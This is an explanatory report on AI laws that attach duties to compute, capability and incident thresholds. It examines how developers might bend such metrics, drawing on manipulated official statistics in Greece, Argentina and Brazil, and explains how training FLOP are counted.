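# Protecting the Integrity of AI Metrics That Trigger Legal Duties

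## How AI laws attach duties to numbers

Since 2023, governments that want to regulate the most powerful AI models have mostly used numbers to identify them. In the European Union, a company that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train a general-purpose model must notify the regulator within two weeks. Unless it persuades the regulator to exempt the model, it then takes on duties that don't apply to makers of smaller models. California, New York and Illinois have set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

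A trigger metric is a measured quantity that brings a legal duty into force when it passes a set level, called the threshold, or when someone counts an event of a certain kind. Speed limits work similarly, but the police measure the driver's speed. In AI, the developer, meaning the company that trains a model and reports its metrics, usually produces the figure that determines whether the law applies to it.

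### Compute, capability and incidents

AI laws now use three kinds of trigger metrics: counts of computation, measures of what a model can do, and incident reports.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers by a chip. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, says compute appeals to legislators because it is "easy to count and hard to fake". That may be true of the arithmetic, but it is less true of the records, which are held by the developer and whoever rents it the chips. Compute thresholds do still limit the number of models covered. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and Rijo puts far fewer above 10^26.

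The count can have legal effect before it is complete, so the trigger metric is sometimes a forecast. A European developer must give notice once it knows that its model will cross the threshold. In California and New York, a company can qualify by starting a training run that it intends to take past 10^26.

Capability measures are meant to capture what actually worries legislators. Most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In the EU, capability is formally the main test, and compute is a shortcut to it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to judge with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has them. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the law's explanatory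 preamble, describes that figure as an initial threshold that officials should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

The American states handle capability differently. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, the thresholds at which it would consider a model capable of contributing to a catastrophe, and the precautions that follow. The developer picks the thresholds, but once it has published them it is liable for failing to comply with its own framework, so a number that began as company policy acquires legal force.

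Incident reports differ from the other families of metrics because their threshold is effectively one, so a single reportable incident starts a deadline. A reportable incident is an event that a law requires a developer to report to a public body, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model.

### Which laws use which numbers

| Law | Compute threshold | Capability measure | Revenue test | In force |
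|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Benchmarks and other indicators | None | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Thresholds set by the developer | More than $500 million a year | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Thresholds set by the developer | More than $500 million a year | January 1, 2027 |
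| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Thresholds set by the developer | More than $500 million a year | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | None | None | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

The four laws in the upper rows also make developers report incidents. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, used its threshold to decide which companies had to report on their training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order, but the state laws use the same figure, 10^26.

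Those state laws have two tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", who must publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a framework and summarize their risk assessments. Accountants and tax authorities already examine revenue for reasons unrelated to AI.

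The three statutes look alike because legislators copied from one another. New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the main change in scope was to replace a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the first of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the Illinois act takes effect at the same time as New York's, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later (DLA Piper, 2026).

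There is no published number at the federal level. In June 2026, a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In late July, it was still unclear how the review would run, what counted as a frontier model, and whether companies could really decline, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The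 Information, 2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

If the threshold is secret, a developer cannot trim a training run to finish just under it, but it also cannot tell in advance whether it is covered. Secrecy also moves discretion from the company to the government, where it is no easier to inspect, because outsiders cannot check whether officials treated two similar models alike.

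### Five links, and who holds them

Every trigger metric goes through the same five steps and can go wrong at any of them. The steps are defining the quantity, measuring it, reporting the result, checking the report, and deciding the legal consequences.

In the EU, public officials set the compute threshold and decide whether a model meets the test, but the developer measures the compute. Legislators wrote the definition, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the threshold through secondary legislation. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must report its model and send the information needed to show that it meets the test. The developer may also argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the test. The Commission checks those arguments and makes the decision. If it learns of a model that nobody reported, it can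 designate that model itself, and it must publish a list of the models it has classified.

California's reporting requirement is a weak check on training compute, because the report that accompanies a new frontier model does not have to include it. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations is, by its own count, outside the law, and no statute requires it to explain the estimate. The Attorney General can sue if the estimate is wrong, but only after someone notices the error.

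The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must include names, addresses, owners and contacts, along with anything else the office requires, so the office could presumably ask for a compute total. Even then, only companies that already consider themselves covered by the law would file.

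The same circularity affects the Illinois audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only large frontier developers must hire an auditor, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Auditors can therefore test how covered companies behave, but not whether a company that never hired an auditor was right to decide it was not covered.

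For capability thresholds in the three states, the developer controls the first three links: it chooses the measure, runs the test and publishes a summary. The legislature defines incidents, and the developer is usually the first to know of one, but members of the public may report them too.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes California's approach as one that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain power to verify what companies report. For the compute count, California has developed the trust part much further than the verification part. The state's legislators seem to have seen this problem. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders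 can verify that a developer is covered.

### Which way the incentives point

A developer near a threshold would like a low compute count, few reportable incidents, and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. In its marketing, it wants its model to look highly capable, because customers and investors notice the top-ranked model.

These wishes conflict because the same skill often raises both kinds of score. A model that is good at finding bugs in its owner's software is also good at finding security flaws in someone else's. One way a company can satisfy both wishes is to vary elicitation, which is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. The company can try hard on the coding benchmark and less hard on the hacking test, and still report both scores truthfully.

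A company's incentive to understate its compute depends heavily on how close it is to the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations exceeds the state threshold under any plausible accounting method, so its developer would gain little by understating the figure. For a model at 1.05 × 10^26, a five percent difference in method decides whether a statute applies.

Developers do not always follow the incentive to understate danger. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it placed the reasoning version in the "High" category for biological capability under its own safety framework, as Rijo notes. That category carries more burdensome requirements. OpenAI made this choice before any of the state laws took effect, so it is weak evidence of how developers behave under legal penalties, but it does count against the assumption that every self-reported danger score is an understatement.

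The easiest way to influence a metric may be to change its definition, which requires no misreporting. SB 53's sponsors narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and took away the Attorney General's power to change by regulation who counts as a covered developer. The higher threshold removed every company with revenue between the two figures from the upper tier.

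### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Social scientists described this kind of problem long before AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, stated what is now called Goodhart's law: a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, better fits a regulator facing a company. Under this law, the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

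Both laws are broad enough to cover almost any problem with a metric. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made them more useful by separating four mechanisms. In the paper's setup, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but cannot fully observe it, so it acts on a metric, M, and sets a threshold, c. For AI law, G would be something like how dangerous a model is, and M would be the FLOP count or test score.

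Regressional Goodhart can occur without anyone misbehaving. If M equals G plus random noise, then selecting high values of M also selects lucky noise. A school that gives a prize for the best mark in one exam rewards luck on the day as well as knowledge. Suppose that true ability and noise are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A model that scores 20 points above average is then expected to be only 10 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

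Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop tracking the damage when the damage gets serious. A link between compute and capability measured in one generation of models could fail in the same way in a later one.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and what it is meant to track. Holding a match under a thermometer, for example, raises the reading but leaves the room cold. A regulator would make this mistake if it tried to reduce danger by pushing developers to lower their FLOP totals, and developers could do so without losing capability.

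Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. The standard example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The reward changed what people wanted, and they raised the metric in a way the authorities had not foreseen. With danger thresholds, the regulated party wants the number to stay low, but the logic is the same. The developer looks for any way to keep M low without giving up much of what it values, and it knows its own systems far better than the regulator does.

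### Wrong in three different ways

People who call a metric unreliable can be describing different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A hypothetical model that actually took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train would be above the threshold in all three states.

Suppose first that an engineer's spreadsheet omits a month of fine-tuning, and the company honestly believes that the total is 9 × 10^25. The metric is inaccurate, and better record-keeping would fix it. Across many companies, such mistakes would probably make some totals too high and others too low.

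If somebody left the month out on purpose, the metric is manipulated, and the error favors the company. A company can also manipulate a metric without lying. Where the rules allow several ways of estimating a total, it can run all of them and report the lowest. The range of figures that permitted methods can produce is the company's methodological discretion, and the wider that range is, the less the company needs to lie to get a figure it likes. The state laws give limited protection. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A FLOP total may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, and even if it does, a figure from a permitted method seems likely to qualify for the exception.

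Even an accurate count of training compute can miss the danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this is already happening, because capability increasingly comes from computation at the time of use (inference) as well as from training. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or sample many answers and keep the best. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation at inference. These figures are not measurements, but if they are roughly right, such a model would fall below both the European and American thresholds, and a flawless audit of its training logs would confirm this. None of the compute thresholds that Ansari reviews takes inference into account.

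The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk regardless of its FLOP count. The criteria listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu include benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use, and whether it has reached 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In the three states, the law does not cover a model below 10^26 operations unless the legislature changes the definition.

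## How governments have manipulated official statistics

A company that reports its own training compute is in roughly the same position as a finance ministry that reports its own deficit. Each holds the raw data, does the calculation and bears the consequences if the result crosses a threshold. Finance ministries have been in that position for decades, and auditors have shown, item by item, what was wrong with some of their worst figures.

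Official statistics are figures that public bodies produce and publish for general use, such as inflation or the public deficit. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022) argues that governments seldom manipulate these figures in the way people usually imagine, with a minister forcing statisticians who know the right number to publish a different one. The study covers Greece's deficit in the 2000s, Argentina's inflation rate from 2007 to 2015, and Brazil's debt and deficit from 2012 to 2015. It draws on several hundred documents and interviews with almost a dozen people close to the events, including former finance ministers of Greece and Brazil and the official whom Argentina's government had removed from the inflation department.

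### Four ways to bend a number

Aragão and Linsi use the term "outright manipulation" for cases where a government publishes a figure that its statisticians know to be wrong and that no legitimate method could produce. This takes an unusually strong executive, and it causes a scandal if the public finds out.

Where nobody knows the true figure, statisticians can choose a convenient guess. The economic historian Morten Jerven found that some West African governments did not have even roughly correct figures for population or national income. A politician there doesn't have to force a statistician to falsify a result, because the statistician has to guess anyway and can choose a number the politician likes without feeling dishonest.

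Even when statisticians have good data, a government can press them to choose the permitted method that gives the most flattering result. International manuals allow several methods because countries differ in their economies and records. The choice of method can change the result enormously. Aragão and Linsi cite a study that valued foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies at anywhere from 22 to 156 percent of Denmark's GDP, depending on which accepted method the researchers used. They concede that this example is extreme.

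A government can also change the activity being measured and leave the calculation alone. Shortly before the euro began, France took over the pension liabilities of the phone company France Télécom in return for a single payment of 37.5 billion francs. European accounting rules let it book the payment as income at once and the pensions as spending in later years, which helped bring the French deficit just under the limit for joining the currency. Because this tactic requires no miscalculation or help from statisticians, it suits countries whose statistical offices have strong professional independence, meaning the freedom to choose methods and publish results without political direction.

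Aragão and Linsi found that outright manipulation was rare in the three countries they studied, and that the other tactics were more common. They chose well-known scandals, so they draw no conclusion about how often governments cheat in general. But this choice probably strengthens their finding about methods, because crude lies should be easier to expose than clever choices of accounting rules, and so should be overrepresented among known scandals.

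### Georgiou's model of how it happens

Andreas Georgiou became head of Greece's statistical office in 2010 and later faced criminal charges over the deficit figures it published. His paper *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* breaks any case of manipulation into components so reformers can see which one to fix.

Drivers are the reasons someone wants a different figure, such as an election or a debt payment tied to inflation. Enabling conditions are the weaknesses that make interference possible, such as letting ministers see figures before publication or control the hiring and firing of statisticians. Methods are the ways people interfere, from altering source data to threatening staff. Agents are the people who interfere, and they may be officials in other departments who supply the raw data.

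Enabling conditions can exist for years before anyone exploits them. Georgiou warns against concluding that a statistical office's place inside a finance ministry is harmless just because there has been no interference so far. The ministry can still interfere once a strong enough driver appears. Enabling conditions also tend to occur together. A minister whose ministry contains the office will probably also see its figures early and have a say over its staff. Governments will always want low deficits, so changing the conditions usually achieves more than trying to change the drivers.

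Georgiou also sorts the outward forms of manipulation from crude to sophisticated. The crude forms include altering a result and suppressing a finished one. In the 1970s, the leader of the Central African Republic reportedly had a million people added to a census that had counted about two million. In 2005, political supervisors at the US Justice Department told the head of its statistics bureau to delete from a news release some references to harsher police treatment of black and Hispanic drivers. The head refused and lost the job. The department put the report online without a news release, and journalists did not find it.

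In more sophisticated cases, governments write the measurement rules to suit themselves. Under EU rules, a government's unpaid bills to suppliers do not count toward its official debt. Statisticians wanted to change this in 2013, but the national treasuries refused. According to one press account that Georgiou quotes, Belgium's unpaid bills were between 1 and 1.5 billion euros before 2006 and exceeded 5 billion from 2014. Aragão and Linsi's four types of manipulation do not clearly include suppression or biasing the rules from the start.

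Georgiou calls all of this corruption, whereas Aragão and Linsi think the line between acceptable and manipulated figures is blurred. The two accounts differ most over incompetence. Georgiou does not count honest errors or a lack of skill as manipulation, unless officials resist fixing a weakness that happens to serve political interests. Greece is a good test of that exception.

### Greece and the 3 percent limit

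EU countries that wanted to adopt the euro had to keep their public deficits within 3 percent of GDP, and members that exceed that limit can face an "excessive deficit procedure." Each government reports its deficit to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, every April and October, so the regulated party in effect calculates the metric that can trigger the procedure.

As of March 2004, Greece's official deficit for each year from 1998 to 2003 was 2.5 percent of GDP or lower. A new government then accused its predecessor of falsifying the accounts and invited Eurostat in. By September, the deficit for every one of those years was above 3 percent, and the 1999 figure had risen from 1.8 to 3.4 percent. Unrecorded military spending was a large part of the problem. In 2000, it came to 1.9 percent of GDP.

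The European Commission's *Annex 1* (2010) describes the best-documented single alteration, which took place in Greece in 2009. In March, the directorate that kept the government debt database at the General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, calculated an adjustment of 495 million euros for interest that had built up in 2008. Senior officials in the accounting office changed the figure to 45 million before passing it to the national statistical service, which apparently did not know about the change. This understated the 2008 deficit by 450 million euros, or 0.19 percent of GDP. The wrong figure went to Eurostat in April and again on October 2.

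After an election brought in a new government, Greece sent Eurostat the correct figure on October 21. When Eurostat asked what had happened, the accounting office replied that it had supplied correct figures and could not know how wrong ones had got into the tables. The statistical service then produced the accounting office's emails from March, whose attached tables contained the 45 million figure. Those tables also contained a correction for cancelled swaps, a type of financial contract. Someone in the accounting office had entered the correct amount and then offset it with an equal amount of the opposite sign.

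It is hard to call this anything but outright manipulation, which is a reason to treat Aragão and Linsi's finding with some care. Still, it accounted for only a small part of the revision. According to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), the reported 2008 deficit rose from 5.0 percent of GDP in the April report to 7.7 percent on October 21, a difference of about 6.3 billion euros. The interest and swap items, together with a third item that the accounting office had also misreported, came to 960 million euros, or about 15 percent of that difference.

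Hospital debts were the largest item, at 2.6 billion euros, and political pressure seems to have pushed the figure both down and up. The statistical service had earlier reduced the debt total found by a survey of hospitals. After the election, the finance ministry told the service to record 2.5 billion euros of the debts in 2008, but the European Commission received no evidence that they belonged in that year. In the days before the second October report, the head of the statistical service repeatedly contacted Eurostat to complain of political interference. A new government has a motive to shift bad figures into its predecessor's accounts, so a correction that makes a figure worse is not necessarily honest.

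The deficit for 2009 itself is the more famous number. Its official value rose almost eightfold in two years:

| When | 2009 deficit, % of GDP | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | 2 | Forecast before the year began |
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | Planned deficit reported to Eurostat |
| Mid-2009 | 6 | Forecast using two quarters of data |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | New government's forecast |
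| April 2010 | 13.6 | Estimate from data for the whole year |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Estimate after Eurostat used new audit powers |

The forecasts of 2 and 6 percent come from Aragão and Linsi, and those of 3.7 and 12.5 percent from the European Commission. For the October figure, Aragão and Linsi give 12.7 percent, while an EU decision published on EUR-Lex gives 12¾ percent. When the 13.6 percent estimate came out, an EU official told reporters that swaps arranged by Goldman Sachs to conceal Greek debt were "not in the numbers yet" (ForexLive, 2010). The final figure appears in Agence Europe's *First "reliable" Greek statistics in five years* (2010). The Eurogroup (2010), the body of euro-area finance ministers, noted the next day that Eurostat had validated the 2009 data.

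Much of that rise had causes other than deception. The early figures were forecasts, and a severe recession was cutting tax revenue. George Papaconstantinou, who became finance minister in October 2009, told Aragão and Linsi that, by some estimates, lost revenue explained as much as half of the upward revisions. The outgoing government had also spent more than it had budgeted in an election year, and the state knew little about preparing a sound budget. Aragão and Linsi conclude that Greek officials mostly made convenient guesses. They probably knew that their forecasts were at the very low end of what was realistic, but not how far off they were.

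Greek governments deserve a harsher judgment under Georgiou's exception for neglected weaknesses, and the record seems to support it. Eurostat had been pointing out gaps in military and social security data since at least 1994, and successive governments left many of them unfixed. When a statistics office cannot measure the deficit properly, its government has room to guess the figure every year.

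Eurostat accepted the 5.0 percent figure in April 2009, although it had visited Greece ten times since 2004 and formally questioned its data five times. It had no power to audit, and the European Commission admitted that the rules relied on good faith and did not provide for deliberate misreporting. Eurostat could check whether the statistical service applied the right methods, but the false interest figure had entered the data one step earlier, in the accounting office.

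### Argentina's inflation index

Argentina had a direct financial motive to understate inflation. After defaulting in 2001, the government let creditors exchange their bonds for new local-currency bonds whose value rose with the official inflation index. By 2007, 39 percent of the public debt was linked to the index in this way, so the government saved money on every point of inflation that the index missed. An election was also due that year.

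Aragão and Linsi reconstruct the events from court documents and an interview with Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index at Argentina's national statistics institute. In May 2006, the domestic trade secretary, Guillermo Moreno, asked her team which products they priced and in which shops. He presumably meant to pressure those shopkeepers, which would have lowered the index without any change to how it was calculated. The team refused because the law protected that information. Moreno then called the method "unpatriotic" and pressed for changes with daily demands and threats, but the team refused again.

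In January 2007, the government replaced Bevacqua with a loyalist, Beatriz Paglieri. The first changes were modest. The institute switched to a health insurance plan whose price had risen less, stopped surveying hotels in favor of figures from the government's tourism office, and dropped some foods whose prices had moved "abnormally". These steps did not lower the index enough, and staff were soon excluding every price that had risen by more than 15 percent and adding others, mainly prices that officials had agreed with producers or distributors.

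*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) measured how far Argentina's official price index had strayed by building a separate index from online prices. From October 2007 to March 2011, Cavallo's software visited the website of the country's largest supermarket every day and recorded the price of every product for sale. He averaged the daily price changes within each category of goods and then combined the categories using the official weights. The within-category average is a geometric mean, so if one of two milk brands rises 10 percent and the other doesn't change, the category rises by √(1.10 × 1.00) − 1, or about 4.9 percent. He compared the result with the official index for the same categories, so a difference in coverage could not explain a gap.

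In Argentina, online prices rose by 20.14 percent a year, against 8.38 percent in the official index. Cavallo's comparison is stronger because he also made it in four other countries. In Chile, online prices rose by 3.00 percent a year and the official index by 3.19 percent. Even in Venezuela, where inflation was high, the figures were close, at 27.43 and 29.38 percent. The averages also nearly matched in Brazil and Colombia.

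Cavallo looked for innocent explanations. He also found much higher inflation than the official index showed at a second, smaller supermarket with richer customers. The same was true of the 597 products that had been under government price controls at some point, and of a basket of 45 basic foods matched to the government's own poverty measure. The price of that basket rose by 91 percent online and 31 percent in the official figures. His data cover food, drink and household goods, which make up a little under half of Argentina's consumer price index, but exclude rents and bus fares.

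How the institute altered the figures is less certain. The official index rose and fell at the same times as online prices, but by less, and Cavallo could closely reproduce it by taking one third of the online inflation rate. This suggests to him that somebody was changing the total at the end, which only a handful of people would see, instead of thousands of individual prices. Even when he kept only the goods with the lowest inflation in each subcategory, he could not get inflation as low as the official rate. If he is right, Argentina turned to outright manipulation earlier than Aragão and Linsi's account of gradual escalation implies. But he treats the question as open, and his evidence on it is indirect.

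The false index also distorted poverty figures. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated that 6.69 percent of Argentines were in extreme poverty in early 2011, while the official figure was 2.5 percent.

The government pressured others who published inflation figures. Moreno gave more than half a dozen private consultancies 48 hours to explain their inflation estimates or face fines, and the statistics institute itself reviewed the answers, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentina*. Seven provinces, which depended on federal money, announced that they would stop publishing their own indexes. Cavallo's prices were harder to suppress because he could collect them from abroad. His project's website, *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), published alternative food indexes from 2007 to 2012 using the institute's methods from before the takeover.

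The manipulation benefited the government for a while. By the end of 2013, the government had repaid a large share of its inflation-linked debt on favorable terms. But people in Argentina could see prices rising in the shops, and they increasingly turned to other measures of inflation. The official index and everything else the institute published lost credibility.

### Brazil's late payments

In the early 2010s, Brazil's economy was slowing and President Dilma Rousseff faced an election in 2014. Her government wanted to spend more without appearing to. Aragão and Linsi describe two attempts to do this. In the first, the government asked for a method to be changed.

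The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put Brazil's public debt for 2012 at 68.0 percent of GDP, while the Brazilian central bank's method gave 58.7 percent. The gap came largely from bonds that the central bank held to manage the money supply. The finance minister, Guido Mantega, wrote to the head of the IMF to argue that these bonds put no real strain on the budget. A widely read economics paper had recently claimed that developing countries should keep their debt below 60 percent of GDP, and Brazil exceeded that threshold only under the IMF's method. Aragão and Linsi think Mantega's argument was valid. The IMF discussed it in an appendix and kept using its own figure.

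The second attempt changed the activity being measured. State-owned banks paid out unemployment benefits, family allowances and subsidies on the government's behalf, and the treasury reimbursed them. Brazil measured its deficit on a cash basis, so spending counted only when money left the treasury. If a bank paid out a billion reais of benefits in December and the treasury reimbursed it in January, the recipients got their money on time, but the December deficit was a billion reais smaller. If the treasury kept putting off its payments, the hidden amount grew. The debt figure also excluded these arrears, because the government treated them as part of a service the banks provided.

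Short payment delays had occurred under earlier governments, and some legal advisers thought this made the practice lawful. But the arrears grew gradually from mid-2008 and then very quickly between 2012 and 2014. More detailed public accounts recorded them, but few people looked beyond the headline figures. Nelson Barbosa, a former finance minister, told Aragão and Linsi that the arrears peaked at less than 0.8 percent of GDP.

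The federal audit court eventually rejected the government's 2014 accounts, even though every figure in the deficit calculation followed the accounting rules. The rejection gave Rousseff's opponents, who were already looking for legal grounds, a basis for the charges that led to her removal in August 2016.

### How outsiders detect manipulation

Investigators in Greece and Argentina had emails and witnesses, but most researchers have only the published figures and have to look for signs of interference in them. Aragão and Linsi review a series of such studies, which mostly found modest biases.

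One way to look for manipulation is to compare the same figure across successive editions of a statistical yearbook. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so revisions that keep going the same way are suspicious. Two studies that used this method on EU countries, one by De Castro and colleagues and one by Gandrud and Hallerberg, found that first releases tended to understate the final public debt. Gandrud and Hallerberg also found that the pattern was especially strong before unscheduled elections. Habitual optimism or late-arriving data could also produce such a pattern, although a link with elections makes those explanations less likely. The method also depends on the later figure being sound, and the Greek hospital debts show that it may not be.

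Digit tests rely on Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that range from small to very large, the share of numbers whose first digit is d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 percent start with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. People who invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Michalski and Stoltz tested countries' balance of payments figures, which record transactions with the rest of the world, and found that the figures of countries in economic distress departed from the law. A departure does not prove fraud, because plenty of honest data do not follow the law. Adult heights in centimeters, for example, nearly all start with a 1. Falsified data can also pass the test, since multiplying every number by one third, for instance, leaves the expected pattern intact.

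Researchers can check reported growth against satellite images and electricity records, which do not depend on the statistical office. If the growth is real, night lights and power use should normally increase too. Martinez compared night lights with reported GDP growth in a large sample of developing countries and concluded that autocracies generally overstate their growth. Wallace compared provincial GDP in China with electricity production and consumption, and found the widest gaps during changes in provincial leadership. Neither measure can give the true growth rate, because the energy needed to produce the same output changes, as when an economy moves from steel to software. Clark and colleagues also used night lights to study China, but found that national growth may have been understated. Both findings about China could be true if provincial officials exaggerate growth and the central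 government corrects for it.

Clustering tests are the most relevant to laws with thresholds. The World Bank uses national income per person to help decide which countries can get certain kinds of aid, so a government just above a cutoff has a reason to report slightly lower income. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty found that developing countries tend to sort themselves strategically around these cutoffs. Such a cluster is good evidence that the threshold affects the reported figures. It does not identify which countries responded to the threshold, since some would have landed there anyway, or show whether they altered the figure, chose a convenient method or changed the underlying activity. Detecting a cluster also takes many cases, and so far only a few dozen AI models are anywhere near a legal compute threshold.

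None of these tests would have found the missing 450 million euros of Greek interest, which was too small to stand out in a national deficit. It was discovered because the corrected figure led Eurostat to ask questions and the statistical service had kept the emails.

The table sets each of Aragão and Linsi's types beside a hypothetical AI counterpart.

| Type of manipulation | Example from official statistics | Possible AI counterpart |
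|---|---|---|
| Publishing a figure known to be false | Greece's interest adjustment | A developer's logs show 1.2 × 10^26 operations and it reports 9 × 10^25 |
| Convenient guessing | Greece's early forecasts for 2009 | A developer that kept no records of some training runs enters a low estimate for them |
| Choosing among permitted methods | Brazil's request to the IMF | A developer runs a hacking benchmark under several permitted settings and reports the lowest score |
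| Changing the underlying activity | Brazil's late payments to state banks | A developer trains a model for less time and has it compute for longer when people use it |

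## How training compute is counted

Developers estimate total training compute with one of two formulas, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips. A developer can apply both in good faith to the same model and get totals on opposite sides of 10^26. The total also depends on which work counts as training, and the European rules cover this in far more detail than California's.

### Counting from the model's design

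The first formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). A token counts each time the model is trained on it.

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommends this formula for most cases. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some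 of their parameters for each token, so P should include only the active parameters.

For a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 4 × 10^13 training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4 percent below the American states' threshold. If the developer then uses 10 percent more compute on further training, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

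The formula also leaves out some of the computation. Language models compare each token with earlier ones in the text, a step called attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They call this gap of about 6 percent small. It usually is, but the model in the example is only 4 percent below the threshold. If attention raised its count by the same proportion, the first stage of training alone would come to about 1.03 × 10^26.

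### Counting from the chips

The second formula is C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed the chips would perform 2.59 × 10^26 operations. They never reach full speed, because they have to wait for data from memory and for the results of earlier calculations. At 40 percent utilisation the total is 1.04 × 10^26, and at 35 percent it is 9.1 × 10^25. The total reaches 10^26 at 38.6 percent utilisation.

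Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at 20 to 60 percent. An outsider who knew everything about this cluster except its utilisation could therefore place the total anywhere from 5.2 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26. The developer can use its logs to make a much more precise estimate, but it still has to choose what to average, for example whether to include hours lost to crashes.

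A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. It can typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an engineer who used the 16-bit rating for an 8-bit run would report half the true total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all operations equally whatever their precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

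Another choice is whether to count calculations that the chips repeat. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, a third more. Under the guidelines, developers need not count this recomputation. A developer that measures utilisation directly from chip activity might still include it, while one that uses the first formula leaves it out.

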